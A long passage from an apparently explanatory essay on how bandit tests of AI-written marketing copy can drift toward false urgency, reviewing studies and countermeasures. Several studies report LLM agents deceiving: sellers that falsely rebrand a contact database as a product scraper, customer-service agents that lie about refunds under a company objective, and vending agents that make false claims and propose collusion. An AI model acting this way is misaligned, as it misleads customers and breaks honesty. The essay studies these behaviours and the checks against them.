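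A second experiment with a model from the same family found no such effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of customer service at companies that profit by denying customers what they are owed. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on outcomes that favoured the company. One method, which closely resembled rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the best of several attempts. None of the rewards for the company's preferred outcome significantly raised the rate of lying, while training on outcomes that favoured the customer significantly lowered it. The experiments were small and may have missed a modest increase, but they are a reason not to assume that commercial rewards always make a model less honest.

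### Sellers that could see what sold

Results can change the copy without retraining, because an operator can put them in the prompt. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 rounds of rewriting, so their experiment is the closest of these to the shop's loop.

The products were real tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. Tang and colleagues took ten tools for each platform from a public store, ran each one on 30 Amazon products or Instagram accounts, and checked whether it returned each of 12 fields, such as price or star rating. This gave 360 questions per platform and a record of which tools could answer each one.

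An AI agent wrote each tool's description, and another AI agent did the buying. In every round:

1. Each seller gets its tool's original description, an example of the tool's real output, all ten current descriptions, and the number of times buyers chose each tool in the previous round.
2. The prompt tells the seller that its objective is to be selected more often in the next round. It neither asks for honesty nor suggests exaggeration.
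3. The seller rewrites its description, in at most 300 characters, or keeps it.
4. A buyer works through the 360 questions and picks one tool for each, seeing only the descriptions, in a random order. It has no memory of earlier questions.

Tang and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if it named a field missing from the example output the seller had seen. All five models they tested as sellers added claims, including some for fields that their tools usually failed to return, but four of them made few unsupported claims. On Amazon, those four ended with at most 0.8 unsupported claims per description, compared with about 0.5 in the human vendors' originals. Sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7.

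The Gemini sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly identical, and the buyers then mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. On Amazon, the share of questions for which buyers chose a working tool fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the judge that counted the claims, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with it on 97–99% of a random sample of decisions. Most of the researchers work at Google, so bias against Gemini is unlikely.

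One tool, a database of contact details for Amazon sellers, could answer none of the 360 questions. Its Gemini seller described it honestly at first and got no buyers. From the fourth round, the seller called it a product scraper, copying the opening and the list of fields from the descriptions of real product scrapers, and buyers chose the tool up to 53 times in a round. In rounds 8 and 14, the seller went back to describing a contact database. Buyers stopped choosing the tool both times, and started again once the seller went back to copying the product scrapers.

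A seller could end up with false copy without inventing a lie at any stage. The product scrapers' descriptions were popular and largely accurate, but they became false when the seller put them on a different product, just as a true "last day" claim becomes false when a shop reuses it after the sale.

The other four models faced the same incentive with the same contact database, but all of them ended the run describing it as a source of seller contacts. Claude Opus 5's last description began "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products". The same buyer agent did not select the database in the final round under any of these four models. So every market offered rewards for false claims, but whether sellers made such claims depended on the model.

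Tang and colleagues didn't run sellers without the selection counts, so it is unclear how much Gemini was responding to results and how much it was inflating descriptions out of habit, as it might whenever it is asked to improve one. Unsupported claims rose from the first rewrites, when the sellers had little feedback to learn from, which suggests the cause was partly habit. The contact database's seller returned to false claims after sales stopped, which suggests that feedback had an effect. However, each rewrite began in a new session, so the seller could see only that buyers had ignored its product and chosen others.

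They tested different wordings of the objective in shorter Amazon runs with Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a request to describe only what the tool returns. Another replaced the objective with a statement that revenue depended entirely on being selected.

| Seller model | Objective | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be selected more often | 3.9 | 41% |
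| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same, plus a request for accuracy | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue depends on selection | 5.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Be selected more often | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same, plus a request for accuracy | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue depends on selection | 0.5 | 92% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed most of the problem for Gemini, but El and Zou's prompts had a similar sentence from the start and didn't prevent all misrepresentation. Tang and colleagues also cite a study of reputation penalties in which merchant agents invented product features even after being told to be honest. A vendor who profits from exaggeration also has little reason to add the sentence.

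With the four more honest models, buyers were more successful at the end than at the start in 11 of the 16 markets, because competing sellers replaced vague phrases with the names of fields their tools actually returned. Selecting the copy that readers choose can therefore improve it when the writer claims only what its evidence supports and readers want accurate information.

False claims faced unusually few penalties in this market, though, because a buyer that picked a useless tool could not remember it, leave a bad review or ask for a refund. The buyer was also a language model choosing between feature lists, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to deadlines.

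### Whether a model that contradicts its own evidence lacks intent

The shop's bandit stored only counts, so it could not have intended to deceive anyone. The seller agents in the *Toolflation* market, by contrast, had the product's real output in their prompts when they wrote its description. By the end, about half of the Gemini sellers' claims did not appear in that output.

That alone doesn't prove they were lying. A field missing from one example might appear for other products. Two tools also never produced a usable example, so their sellers had nothing to check against, and every field they named counted as unsupported. But the request for accuracy reduced Gemini's unsupported claims to 0.8, so the model could distinguish the claims its evidence supported, though it didn't restrict itself to them by default. This is closer to the indifference in Michael Klenk's account of manipulation,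 or the recklessness in Marcia Baron's, than to ignorance. The prompt also asked each seller to explain its decision, and Tang and colleagues have published the explanations, so anyone can check whether a seller wrote that it knew a claim was false.

Before each conversation in their customer service test, Liu and colleagues gave the model the company's policy and the customer's record and asked it a neutral question, such as whether this customer was entitled to a refund. Then they gave it a private business objective that favoured refusing, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer. They scored the conversation for lying only if the model had answered the neutral question correctly, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying.

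The 18 models lied in about 24–25% of cases on average. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its cases. Without the business objective, none of the models with reported results lied more than 2.1% of the time. Some of the lies were about fees or deadlines, which the neutral question didn't cover. For the 15 models with complete records, the average falls from 21.9% to 14.7% when counting only conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed.

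"Without intent" is a poor description of the models that lied often. They gave the right answer when nothing was at stake and a false one when the company stood to gain. This behavior meets Zachary Kenton and colleagues' test of intent, as the shop's bandit did. It also meets Hal Ashton's stricter definition, at least loosely, which the bandit's deception did not, because the models had the information to foresee that the customer would believe something false.

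No audience had selected these lies, because the main experiment neither put test results in the prompt nor trained the models on winning messages. The models had only an objective and an opportunity to lie. A generator of this kind would put false claims into the shop's pool from the first round, and the bandit would only have to identify which ones sell. Customers who trusted the agent would also reward false claims more. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with a distrustful customer and 58% with a trusting one.

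Another experiment gives reason not to call every such claim a lie. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business, and the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception. The study classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude, or a threat. About 65% of the misaligned emails were classed as false factual claims.

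Many of the false claims concerned payments, which the agents could check in a bank ledger. In 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The agents may have been dishonest, or they may have lost track of their own records over a long run. Li and colleagues looked for intent in summaries of the agents' reasoning and found it in 33 of 218 misaligned emails, mostly proposals to collude. Their main judge found no intent in any of the 131 false factual claims. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so those counts are minimums. Another 69 emails looked innocent, but the reasoning behind them showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

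A claim that contradicts the available evidence is only weak evidence of intent unless somebody has also shown that the model can use that evidence correctly. Liu and colleagues showed this ability directly, and the request for accuracy suggests that Gemini has it. It remains uncertain whether the vending agents had it, or the model that invented the silicone in El and Zou's study. This matters little for judging the operator, who told the sellers to get selected more often but didn't ask for false claims and may never have read the descriptions. A company can therefore deceive customers without intending to, even when the model that writes its copy comes close to intending it.

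### False urgency in these experiments

These results cover false statements of fact more than manipulative pressure. El and Zou checked for misrepresentation, invented numbers, populism and unsafe advice, and Tang and colleagues counted product fields. Neither count would show an increase in messages like "only a few left" as a rise in pressure.

Li and colleagues counted artificial urgency as a form of manipulation. False claims and collusion made up about 86% of the misaligned emails, so manipulation and threats together made up at most about 14%, or under 2% of all emails. Misaligned emails of all kinds also became rarer over the simulated year, with the odds falling by about 10% every 30 days, whereas compounding selection would have made them more common. But the feedback was connected to the emails much less directly than in the shop. The agents saw their own sales and their rivals'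 replies, but no system kept or copied emails because of the responses they got.

Liu and colleagues had their judge label pressure and urgency, including deadline and scarcity language. In early checks, its labels differed from those of human readers in about a third of cases, so they left this category out of their results. Software that counts urgent messages for an operator could be similarly unreliable, and the operator would still have to check whether the deadlines are real.

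None of these experiments ran a bandit on real customers, and none tracked urgency or fear in a live campaign. To test the shop's case, a company would have to record every deadline it sent and whether its pricing plans made that deadline true. It would also need a second group of customers who received variants at random, to separate the effect of selection from changes in what the generator writes. El and Zou propose feedback from real people as a next step and suggest that it might reduce the problem, because people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for making things up.

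## Restricting which messages may be tested

An operator who does not want false deadlines can try to keep them out of the test. Restrictions range from a sentence in the generator's prompt to a short list of approved texts. They change which variants compete, but the bandit still sends the best-selling variants more often.

### Honesty instructions

The easiest restriction is to tell the generator what not to write. Google's help page *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* describes a version of this for campaigns whose copy Google's AI writes. For each campaign, advertisers can set up to 25 term exclusions, which ban exact words or phrases, and up to 40 messaging restrictions, which are instructions in ordinary language.

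A list of banned words can easily miss messages it was meant to block. PPC Land, a trade news site for advertisers, reports that excluding the "$" symbol does not stop "Shoes for less than $50" from appearing. Google recommends the instruction "Don't generate assets with prices" instead. Similarly, a shop's ban on "ends tonight" would not block "last few hours".

An instruction to the generator can cover every paraphrase of a banned claim, but Google warns against vague or subjective instructions, and "don't manipulate people" is very vague. "Never mention a deadline" is specific, but it also blocks true deadlines on the four days a year when the shop's sale ends. "Never mention a false deadline" helps only if the generator has the sale's end date.

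Adding the sentence is free, and the shop loses at most the extra revenue from false claims, which is about 1.5% for time limits and 2.9% for low stock by Qubit's averages. The benefit depends on the model. A request for accuracy fixed most of the problem for the Gemini sellers, but El and Zou's models misrepresented some products despite a similar request.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a second model that scores each variant for something unwanted, such as clickbait, so that software can block the worst ones. It works even when the generator ignores its instructions. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, apply one while the generator is still writing:

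1. A language model starts to rewrite a neutral headline and proposes candidates for the next word.
2. For each candidate, a clickbait scorer estimates the probability that the headline so far is clickbait.
3. Another scorer estimates how strongly the headline uses a chosen technique, such as curiosity or emotional framing.
4. The system adjusts the odds of each candidate, picks one, and moves on to the next word.

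If x is the headline so far and y is a candidate word, the adjusted score is

$$\log p_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\, S_{\text{pos}}(x,y) - \lambda_{\text{neg}}\, S_{\text{cb}}(x,y)$$

where S_pos measures the chosen technique, S_cb is the clickbait probability, and the two λ values set how much each one counts. The penalty is gentle. S_cb cannot exceed 1, and the published examples set λ_neg to 1, so even a word that makes the headline certain clickbait keeps about 37% of its odds against a harmless alternative. The system discourages clickbait without forbidding it.

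Aperstein and colleagues did not test the system on real readers, leaving human judgements and real engagement to future work. They trained the clickbait scorer on Reuters headlines and on clickbait versions written by GPT-4o-mini. On new headlines made the same way, it scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the scorer recognises the kind of clickbait that GPT-4o-mini writes. They present only five examples of the rewriting, so nobody knows how much the penalty reduces clicks.

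The examples are not very reassuring. One neutral headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system rewrote it as a question about what was behind the investment. With the penalty, it produced "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which insinuates more. Three of the five rewrites made without the penalty begin with "What is behind", and none of those made with it do. GPT-4o-mini's clickbait included similar phrases, so the scorer may have learned to penalise the phrase rather than the insinuation.

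Aperstein and colleagues treat clickbait as legitimate techniques used to excess, so it makes sense to penalize a message more the more heavily it uses them. This kind of penalty doesn't work for false deadlines, because a false deadline can have the same wording as a true one and so get the same score.

### A 95% filter over many rounds

Suppose the shop has a much better classifier. Its generator writes 1,000 variants, 100 of which are manipulative, and the classifier blocks 95 of those and none of the other 900. That leaves 905 variants to test, of which 5 (about 0.6%) are manipulative. The outcome of the test depends on why the classifier missed those five.

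If the filter's errors are random, every manipulative variant has a 5% chance of passing each check, including variants that passed before. If the shop also rechecks the whole pool every round, and the sales advantage is the same as before, selection multiplies the odds of manipulative copy by 1.2 and the recheck multiplies them by 0.05. For every 900 plain variants, the five manipulative ones fall to an average of 0.3 after one round and 0.02 after two, so manipulative copy dies out.

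If the filter always passes the same five wordings, rechecking removes none of them. The odds start at 5 to 900, or 1 to 180, and

$$\text{odds after } t \text{ rounds} = \frac{1.2^{\,t}}{180}$$

The manipulative share passes half after about 28 rounds. Without the filter, it would have started at 10% and reached half after 12.

| Rounds | No filter | Filter that always misses the same wordings | Filter with random errors, rechecking every round |
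|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 41% | 3% | about 0 |
| 20 | 81% | 18% | about 0 |
| 30 | 96% | 57% | about 0 |
| 40 | 99% | 89% | about 0 |

So a filter with a fixed blind spot delays the drift by about 16 rounds but doesn't stop it. Catching 99 of the 100 instead of 95 would delay it by only about 9 more rounds. With a more realistic sales gain of 2.9%, the manipulative share passes half after about 182 rounds. That takes three and a half years with weekly tests, but less than eight days with hourly ones.

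Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. With a 1.2 advantage, a wording spreads if it passes the filter more than five times in six. Even a poor filter would therefore clear the pool eventually if it randomly caught one manipulative variant in five. An excellent filter would not if it always missed certain manipulative wordings. Average accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, does not distinguish random errors from permanent ones. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so their errors are closer to the permanent kind.

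Rewording can help, because the filter may detect a reworded copy of a message it missed. If rewording makes more than one copy in six detectable, the five wordings die out after all. But a generator that keeps writing new manipulative variants will keep adding some that the filter can't detect.

### Human approval

Meta requires advertisers to approve ad text that its AI suggests before Facebook users can see it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how an advertiser types an ad, a model offers rewrites, and the advertiser selects up to five versions that can be shown. Advertisers can also edit or ignore the suggestions.

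Jiang and colleagues trained a new model, AdLlama, to write text that scored highly on a click-rate predictor built from the results of past ads. For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated a curated set of ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers were more willing to use the suggestions.

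Human approval therefore didn't stop a generator trained on clicks from getting more clicks. Advertisers in both groups had to approve their text, so the experiment can't show how much approval reduced performance. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure whether AdLlama's text was more manipulative. The advertisers were not independent reviewers, since they benefit from copy that works.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that future training could weight a text's click rate by the likelihood that advertisers will select it. This would save advertisers from sorting through suggestions they dislike. It would also train the generator to write text that reviewers approve, including text with problems they fail to notice.

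Evidence on how much reviewers miss comes from doctors who check AI-written replies to patients. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 messages, four of which had errors in the AI's draft. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Someone approving subject lines has less reason to be careful than a doctor, who knows what a wrong answer can do to a patient.

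Running a classifier first could make reviewers less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. If the shop's software marks a variant as "passed" before a person reads it, that person may well miss the same wordings the classifier misses.

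Review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Subject lines are quicker to check. At 15 seconds each, a person could read 1,000 variants in just over four hours, which is practical for a weekly newsletter but not for a system that tests a new batch every hour.

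And to catch a false deadline, even a careful reader would need to look up tomorrow's price.

### Checking claims against live data

Software can look up the price for every variant:

1. It extracts each checkable claim, such as a deadline, stock level, discount or delivery time.
2. It compares each claim with the shop's pricing plans and stock database.
3. It blocks any variant with a claim that the records contradict or do not support.
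4. It checks again just before sending, because stock levels change.

This restriction is the first to target false urgency and false scarcity directly. Agrawal considers such checks essential because a model can invent a discount or stock level even when its prompt contains the correct one. Agrawal warns that a strict check slows the system down and favours safe but weak messages, while a loose one lets errors through. The survey gives no figures for how many false claims these checks catch.

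Software that checks whether a message's deadline is real needs to compare today's price with tomorrow's. A database may list a sale as ending at midnight when another sale at the same price starts a minute later. If the software checked only the end date, it would approve the claim "ends at midnight", although a customer who waits until morning loses nothing.

Vague claims such as "selling fast" also get through, because no record defines "fast." Emotional pressure such as "Don't let your family down" gets through too, because it contains nothing the software can look up.

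Some companies try to reduce invented claims at the source. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PushGen*, describe the notification system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A model watches a video and describes it in words, and a generator uses that description to write notifications in preset styles, such as suspense, emotion and practical. A reward model, trained on small live tests, then picks the one likely to get the most clicks. (Agrawal's survey says that the ranking also rewards novelty, but Bie and colleagues describe only click comparisons.)

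Bie and colleagues explored training the generator on the reward model's scores. But people click much more on notifications that mention a pop idol or a specific number, so the generator could learn to add these whether or not they appear in the video. Bie and colleagues considered such false statements unacceptable, and for now they use the reward model only to choose among finished notifications. Keeping the scores out of training removes one cause of invented details, but they describe no step that compares the finished notification with the video's description.

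### Text extracted from an approved source

A generator that can only copy from an approved text has little room to invent anything. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, tested this approach on email subject lines at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor emails posts to its users, and it used to take the first few words of the post as the subject line. This produced some dull subject lines, such as "Good morning neighbors."

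Subject lines written by ChatGPT did worse. For a post about a petition in Papillion, Nebraska, it wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The click rate was 56% of the rate for the post's opening words, which broke off mid-sentence. Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line looked like marketing.

The system they eventually adopted worked like this:

1. The prompt tells ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it, and software cuts the result to ten words.
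2. A reward model predicts whether readers will prefer the extracted line or the post's opening words. Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines from live tests, and it picked the more popular line about 67% of the time.
3. Nextdoor sends the predicted winner.

The table shows how each version changed the number of sessions (visits to Nextdoor), compared with always using the post's opening words.

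| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes it freely | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts it from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT extracts it, and the reward model chooses between that and the opening words | +1% |

The final system also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

At Nextdoor, extracted lines did better than freely written ones. However, Zeng and colleagues did not report a version in which ChatGPT wrote freely and the reward model chose, so it is unclear whether extraction still helps once the system selects for clicks. The results also depend on how ChatGPT wrote in 2023, and a current model might sound less like an advertiser.

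A line copied from a neighbour's post contains no invented facts, and software can confirm the copy by searching the post. But the system still chooses which words to copy, and the ten most clickable words will often be the most upsetting ones. In one test, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" beat "Good morning neighbors." For a health alert, the reward model chose the post's opening words because they conveyed more urgency.

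Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a second guardrail against lines that look like spam or clickbait. The model was trained entirely on readers' clicks, so it can only filter out clickbait while readers avoid clicking on it.

Nextdoor sends each post about 600 times on average, so it also saves money by processing the post once and storing the winning subject line. Storing a filter's results this way would be risky because it would make the filter's random errors permanent. A manipulative variant that passed once by luck would keep passing.

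For a shop, the approved source would probably be its own website. According to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*, Google combines text extracted from the advertiser's landing page with AI-written text based on that page. Google shows the new text only if it expects that text to do better than the advertiser's own. An ad based on a page with a fake countdown could repeat the fake deadline. Google says it reviews and refreshes this text at least every 48 hours, which could be too slow for a sale that ends the same day.

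### Fixed templates

The strictest option is to drop the generator and send only templates that a person has approved. A shop with 30 templates can read all of them quickly. If software fills in the stock levels and dates from live data, those claims will be accurate too.

The loss in performance depends on how good the templates are. Generated text gained only 1–2.5% over well-tuned templates in Agrawal's survey, so a shop that already has good ones may lose very little by keeping them. Agrawal recommends templates anyway for password resets, delivery confirmations and fraud warnings.

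Click rates for templates also typically fall by 15–25% over 30 days, according to Agrawal, who cites no study for this. The survey also says that PushGen kept engagement 18% above that of templates after four weeks, but this figure does not appear in Bie and colleagues' paper.

The bandit still selects among the approved templates. If three of the shop's 30 templates mention low stock and those three sell best, it will use them whenever it can. Even if every message is true, customers will hear about shortages far more often than anyone planned when approving the list.

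### Pressure that the rules permit

If the shop blocks false deadlines, any permitted variant that sells more by pressuring customers still has an advantage, and selection will increase its share in the same way.

Some permitted copy is true but misleading. A shop with a full warehouse can truthfully say "Only three left at this price" if it chose to discount only three items. It can also truthfully say "200 people have viewed this" when the count began last spring. Both claims would pass a check against live data.

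The shop can also change the facts to fit the copy. Suppose its live-data check allows emails to say "ends tonight" only on the four days a year when a sale really ends. Those emails do well, so the shop has an obvious reason to hold more sales. If it holds a one-day sale every week, "ends tonight" is true 52 days a year. Software that tests sale dates the way a bandit tests emails could arrive at the same schedule without anyone planning to pressure customers. A text filter wouldn't catch this because it doesn't check the pricing plan, which now creates the pressure.

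Real deadlines are not clearly better for customers than false ones. Someone who ignored the false midnight deadline could still buy at the same price the next day, whereas someone who misses a real one has to pay more. But a shop that honours its deadlines loses customers who come back on Wednesday and find that the price has gone up. That gives it a reason to limit the number of deadlines, which it would not have if it could make them up.

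There is little direct evidence of how far copy shifts towards kinds of pressure that the rules still allow. The penalised headline about Lockheed Martin looks like a small example of this shift, since the system dropped one clickbait phrase and insinuated something in another way.

PushGen provides some evidence in the other direction. Its available styles included suspense and emotion, and its reward model chose messages by predicted clicks. After Bie and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, suspense rose from 6% to 11.8% of the selected notifications. This seems to be because the reward model preferred newly generated text to the old copy for more videos, 83% compared with 44% before. Among the newly generated texts, suspense stayed at about 14% and emotion at about 13%, while the practical style rose from 4% to 11%. The study compared two generators, not a series of rounds, so it can't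 rule out a gradual drift towards pressure.

### Monitoring drift

A reviewer who reads one message at a time can apply every rule correctly and still miss a shift in the overall mix of messages. An email with a real deadline is fine on its own, but if the share of emails with deadlines rises from 5% to 60%, a shop is treating its customers very differently.

To see the change, the shop has to score everything and track the average:

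1. In every round, a scorer answers the same questions about each variant, such as whether it states a deadline, mentions a shortage, threatens a loss or appeals to guilt.
2. The shop calculates the average for all the variants that the generator wrote.
3. It calculates the average again, this time counting each variant by the number of people who received it.
4. It plots both averages by round.

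If the second average is higher than the first, selection is favouring pressure. If the generator's new variants score higher than the winners it copied, the generator is also adding pressure. These two effects correspond to the two terms of the Price equation and need different remedies. A new prompt or model may fix the generator, but it won't change what customers respond to.

The scorer can misclassify many messages and still show the trend. Suppose it detects 80% of emails that use pressure and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the true share rises from 5% to 20%, the measured share rises from about 9% to 20%. The measured share starts too high, which makes the increase look smaller than it is, but the increase is still obvious.

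This works only if the scorer makes the same kinds of errors throughout. A shop should expect many errors, because the urgency labels in Liu and colleagues' experiment were so unreliable. Rescoring the same old emails every round would show whether the scorer has changed.

The scorer should also be a different model from the filter, or it may share the filter's blind spot. In the earlier example, a scorer that recognised the five wordings would show their share passing 5% after 13 rounds, about 15 rounds before they made up more than half the pool. The shop shouldn't use this scorer to block variants automatically, because selection would then favour whatever the scorer misses. People can check the scorer by reading a random sample of messages each round, along with those sent to the most recipients.

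Nextdoor monitored its system every day, but its purpose was to keep the reward model accurate. Zeng and colleagues compared the model's predictions with users' actual clicks and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the company's systems, states that tasks meant to increase engagement pose no evaluation challenge because engagement metrics are available. If subject lines became more alarming and users clicked on them more, this kind of monitoring would record an improvement.

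Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on it. One simple response is to go back to an earlier pool. If the shop in the example returned to its original 905 variants every 12 rounds, the manipulative share would never reach 5%. The shop would also lose any honest improvements from those rounds, unless someone added them back by hand.

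## Changing what the test rewards

Restricting the messages doesn't change the objective, so the test still rewards whatever pressure the rules permit. An operator can instead change what counts as success. The shop's bandit records a sale when the customer pays, but not that she returned the shoes a week later or unsubscribed the next morning when she saw that the price hadn't changed. If the test counted returns and unsubscribes against a message, the false deadline might lose even though nobody had identified it as false.

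### Costs that the test leaves out

Some of the harms the test doesn't measure fall on the shop, but late. Refunds can take weeks, and lost trust may take months to show up as weaker sales. Other harms never appear in the shop's accounts. A customer may regret a purchase but keep it, thousands of readers may be briefly annoyed, and people may not believe another shop's deadline even when it is real.

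Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise companies to judge tests by a single "overall evaluation criterion" that includes such trade-offs. The criterion has to be measurable within a couple of weeks and still predict how the company will do in the long run. Profit is a poor criterion because a company can increase it for a while by raising prices. Market share is even worse for a search engine, because when the quality of results drops, people have to search more often to find an answer, and the engine's share of searches rises until users leave for a competitor.

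Refunds are the easiest cost to add, since the shop can wait until the return period ends and count only the sales that remain. This may not change the ranking. Suppose 10% of the customers who buy from the plain message return the product, and each return cancels the profit on that sale. The false deadline would still earn more unless over 25% of its buyers returned theirs. When the online retailer discussed earlier began announcing low stock, its return rate rose by 17%. The same relative increase would raise a 10% return rate to only 11.7%.

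### The price of an unsubscribe

Lost subscribers can matter more, because each one takes all their future purchases by email with them. Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu describe how Amazon dealt with this in their book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). Amazon had automated email campaigns and credited each one with the revenue from customers who clicked through. Sending more email could only increase that number, so the campaigns sent more and more until customers complained. Amazon then changed the objective to

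$$\text{value per recipient} = \frac{\sum_i R_i - sL}{n}$$

where Rᵢ is the revenue from recipient i, s is the number of people who unsubscribed, L is the estimated lifetime loss from an unsubscribe, and n is the number of recipients. With L set at only a few dollars, more than half of the campaigns had a negative value. Amazon also changed its unsubscribe page so that people left one family of campaigns by default instead of all its email, which made each unsubscribe less costly.

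The same formula works for the shop, with profit instead of revenue. At a margin of $30 per sale, the plain message earns $0.60 per recipient and the false deadline earns $0.72. The assumed unsubscribe rates are 0.1% of recipients after the plain message and 1.0% after the false deadline.

| Cost of a lost subscriber | Plain message | False deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.600 | $0.720 |
| $5 | $0.595 | $0.670 |
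| $13.33 | $0.587 | $0.587 |
| $20 | $0.580 | $0.520 |

The ranking flips at

$$L^* = \frac{m\,(p_B-p_A)}{u_B-u_A} = \frac{\$30 \times 0.004}{0.009} \approx \$13.33$$

where m is the margin, p is the sales rate and u is the unsubscribe rate. Above that, the bandit favours the plain message without having any information about deadlines.

The example's 20% gain in sales makes the false deadline unusually hard to beat. Qubit reported an average gain of 1.5% for time limits. With that gain and the same unsubscribe rates, the honest message would win once a subscriber was worth more than $1. So a shop that overestimates how much urgency raises sales will also overestimate how much a subscriber must be worth for the honest message to earn more.

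### What a reminder cost a charity

In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) measured gains and losses of this kind for DanChurchAid, a Danish charity. In 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors and told them that an anonymous donor would add 10 kroner for each person who gave within ten days. A week later it sent a reminder to a randomly chosen half, except those who had already given or unsubscribed. The reminder contained no new information.

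| | Email only | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave money | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder brought 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribes. The rise in unsubscribes is unlikely to be due to chance, while the rise in giving narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). The journal version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018), reports the same trade-off. The reminder wasn't deceptive, so the experiment shows that an ordinary nudge can do delayed harm, but it doesn't measure how much a false deadline would add to that harm.

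Damgaard and Gravert estimate that each reminder in their second experiment, a regular monthly email, earned the charity a net 1 krone ($0.18) per recipient. Only about 0.5% of people unsubscribed after it. The reminder in the first experiment appears to have lost the charity money. They estimate that an unsubscriber gives 0.62 kroner less per month, which over a lifetime is worth about 77 kroner today if the charity discounts future income at 10% a year. The 132 extra unsubscribes would then cost about 1.17 kroner per recipient, while the reminder raised only 0.42 kroner more in gifts.

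The calculation is shaky because neither the 0.62 nor the 0.42 differs significantly from zero. These were also among the first emails the charity had sent these donors, so some of the 132 would probably have left at the next email even without the reminder.

Damgaard and Gravert infer from the unsubscribe rate that each email annoys its recipient by the equivalent of 12.95 kroner ($2.35). Few recipients give in any month, so they calculate that the average recipient ends up 1.69 kroner worse off, which is more than the charity gains. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it takes a lot of modelling to put a monetary value on everyone else's annoyance based on the 0.5% who unsubscribed. But Amazon's formula entirely omits the annoyance of readers who stay subscribed.

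Unsubscribes can also come too late for a short test to count. In the second experiment, some donors read that the charity would send only one email in the next three months. Of these, 44 unsubscribed, compared with 71 in a control group of the same size. When the next email came four weeks later, 90 people in the first group unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the control group. Over the two emails the totals were 134 and 141, so the initial reduction of almost 40% had mostly disappeared within a month.

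Delayed effects can also be beneficial. *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?* describes a field experiment at a subscription service, where two emails half a month apart made subscribers 7.4% more likely to still be customers after five months. An operator who accounts for late costs should also count late benefits, or the test will reject useful emails.

### Learned blindness to ads

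Readers can stop responding without unsubscribing. Google found that people who had seen poor ads on its search page became less inclined to click on any ad, while those who had seen good ads became more inclined to.

An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this change, because the two groups are looking at different ads. A gap in clicks could come from the ads or from what people have learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two as follows:

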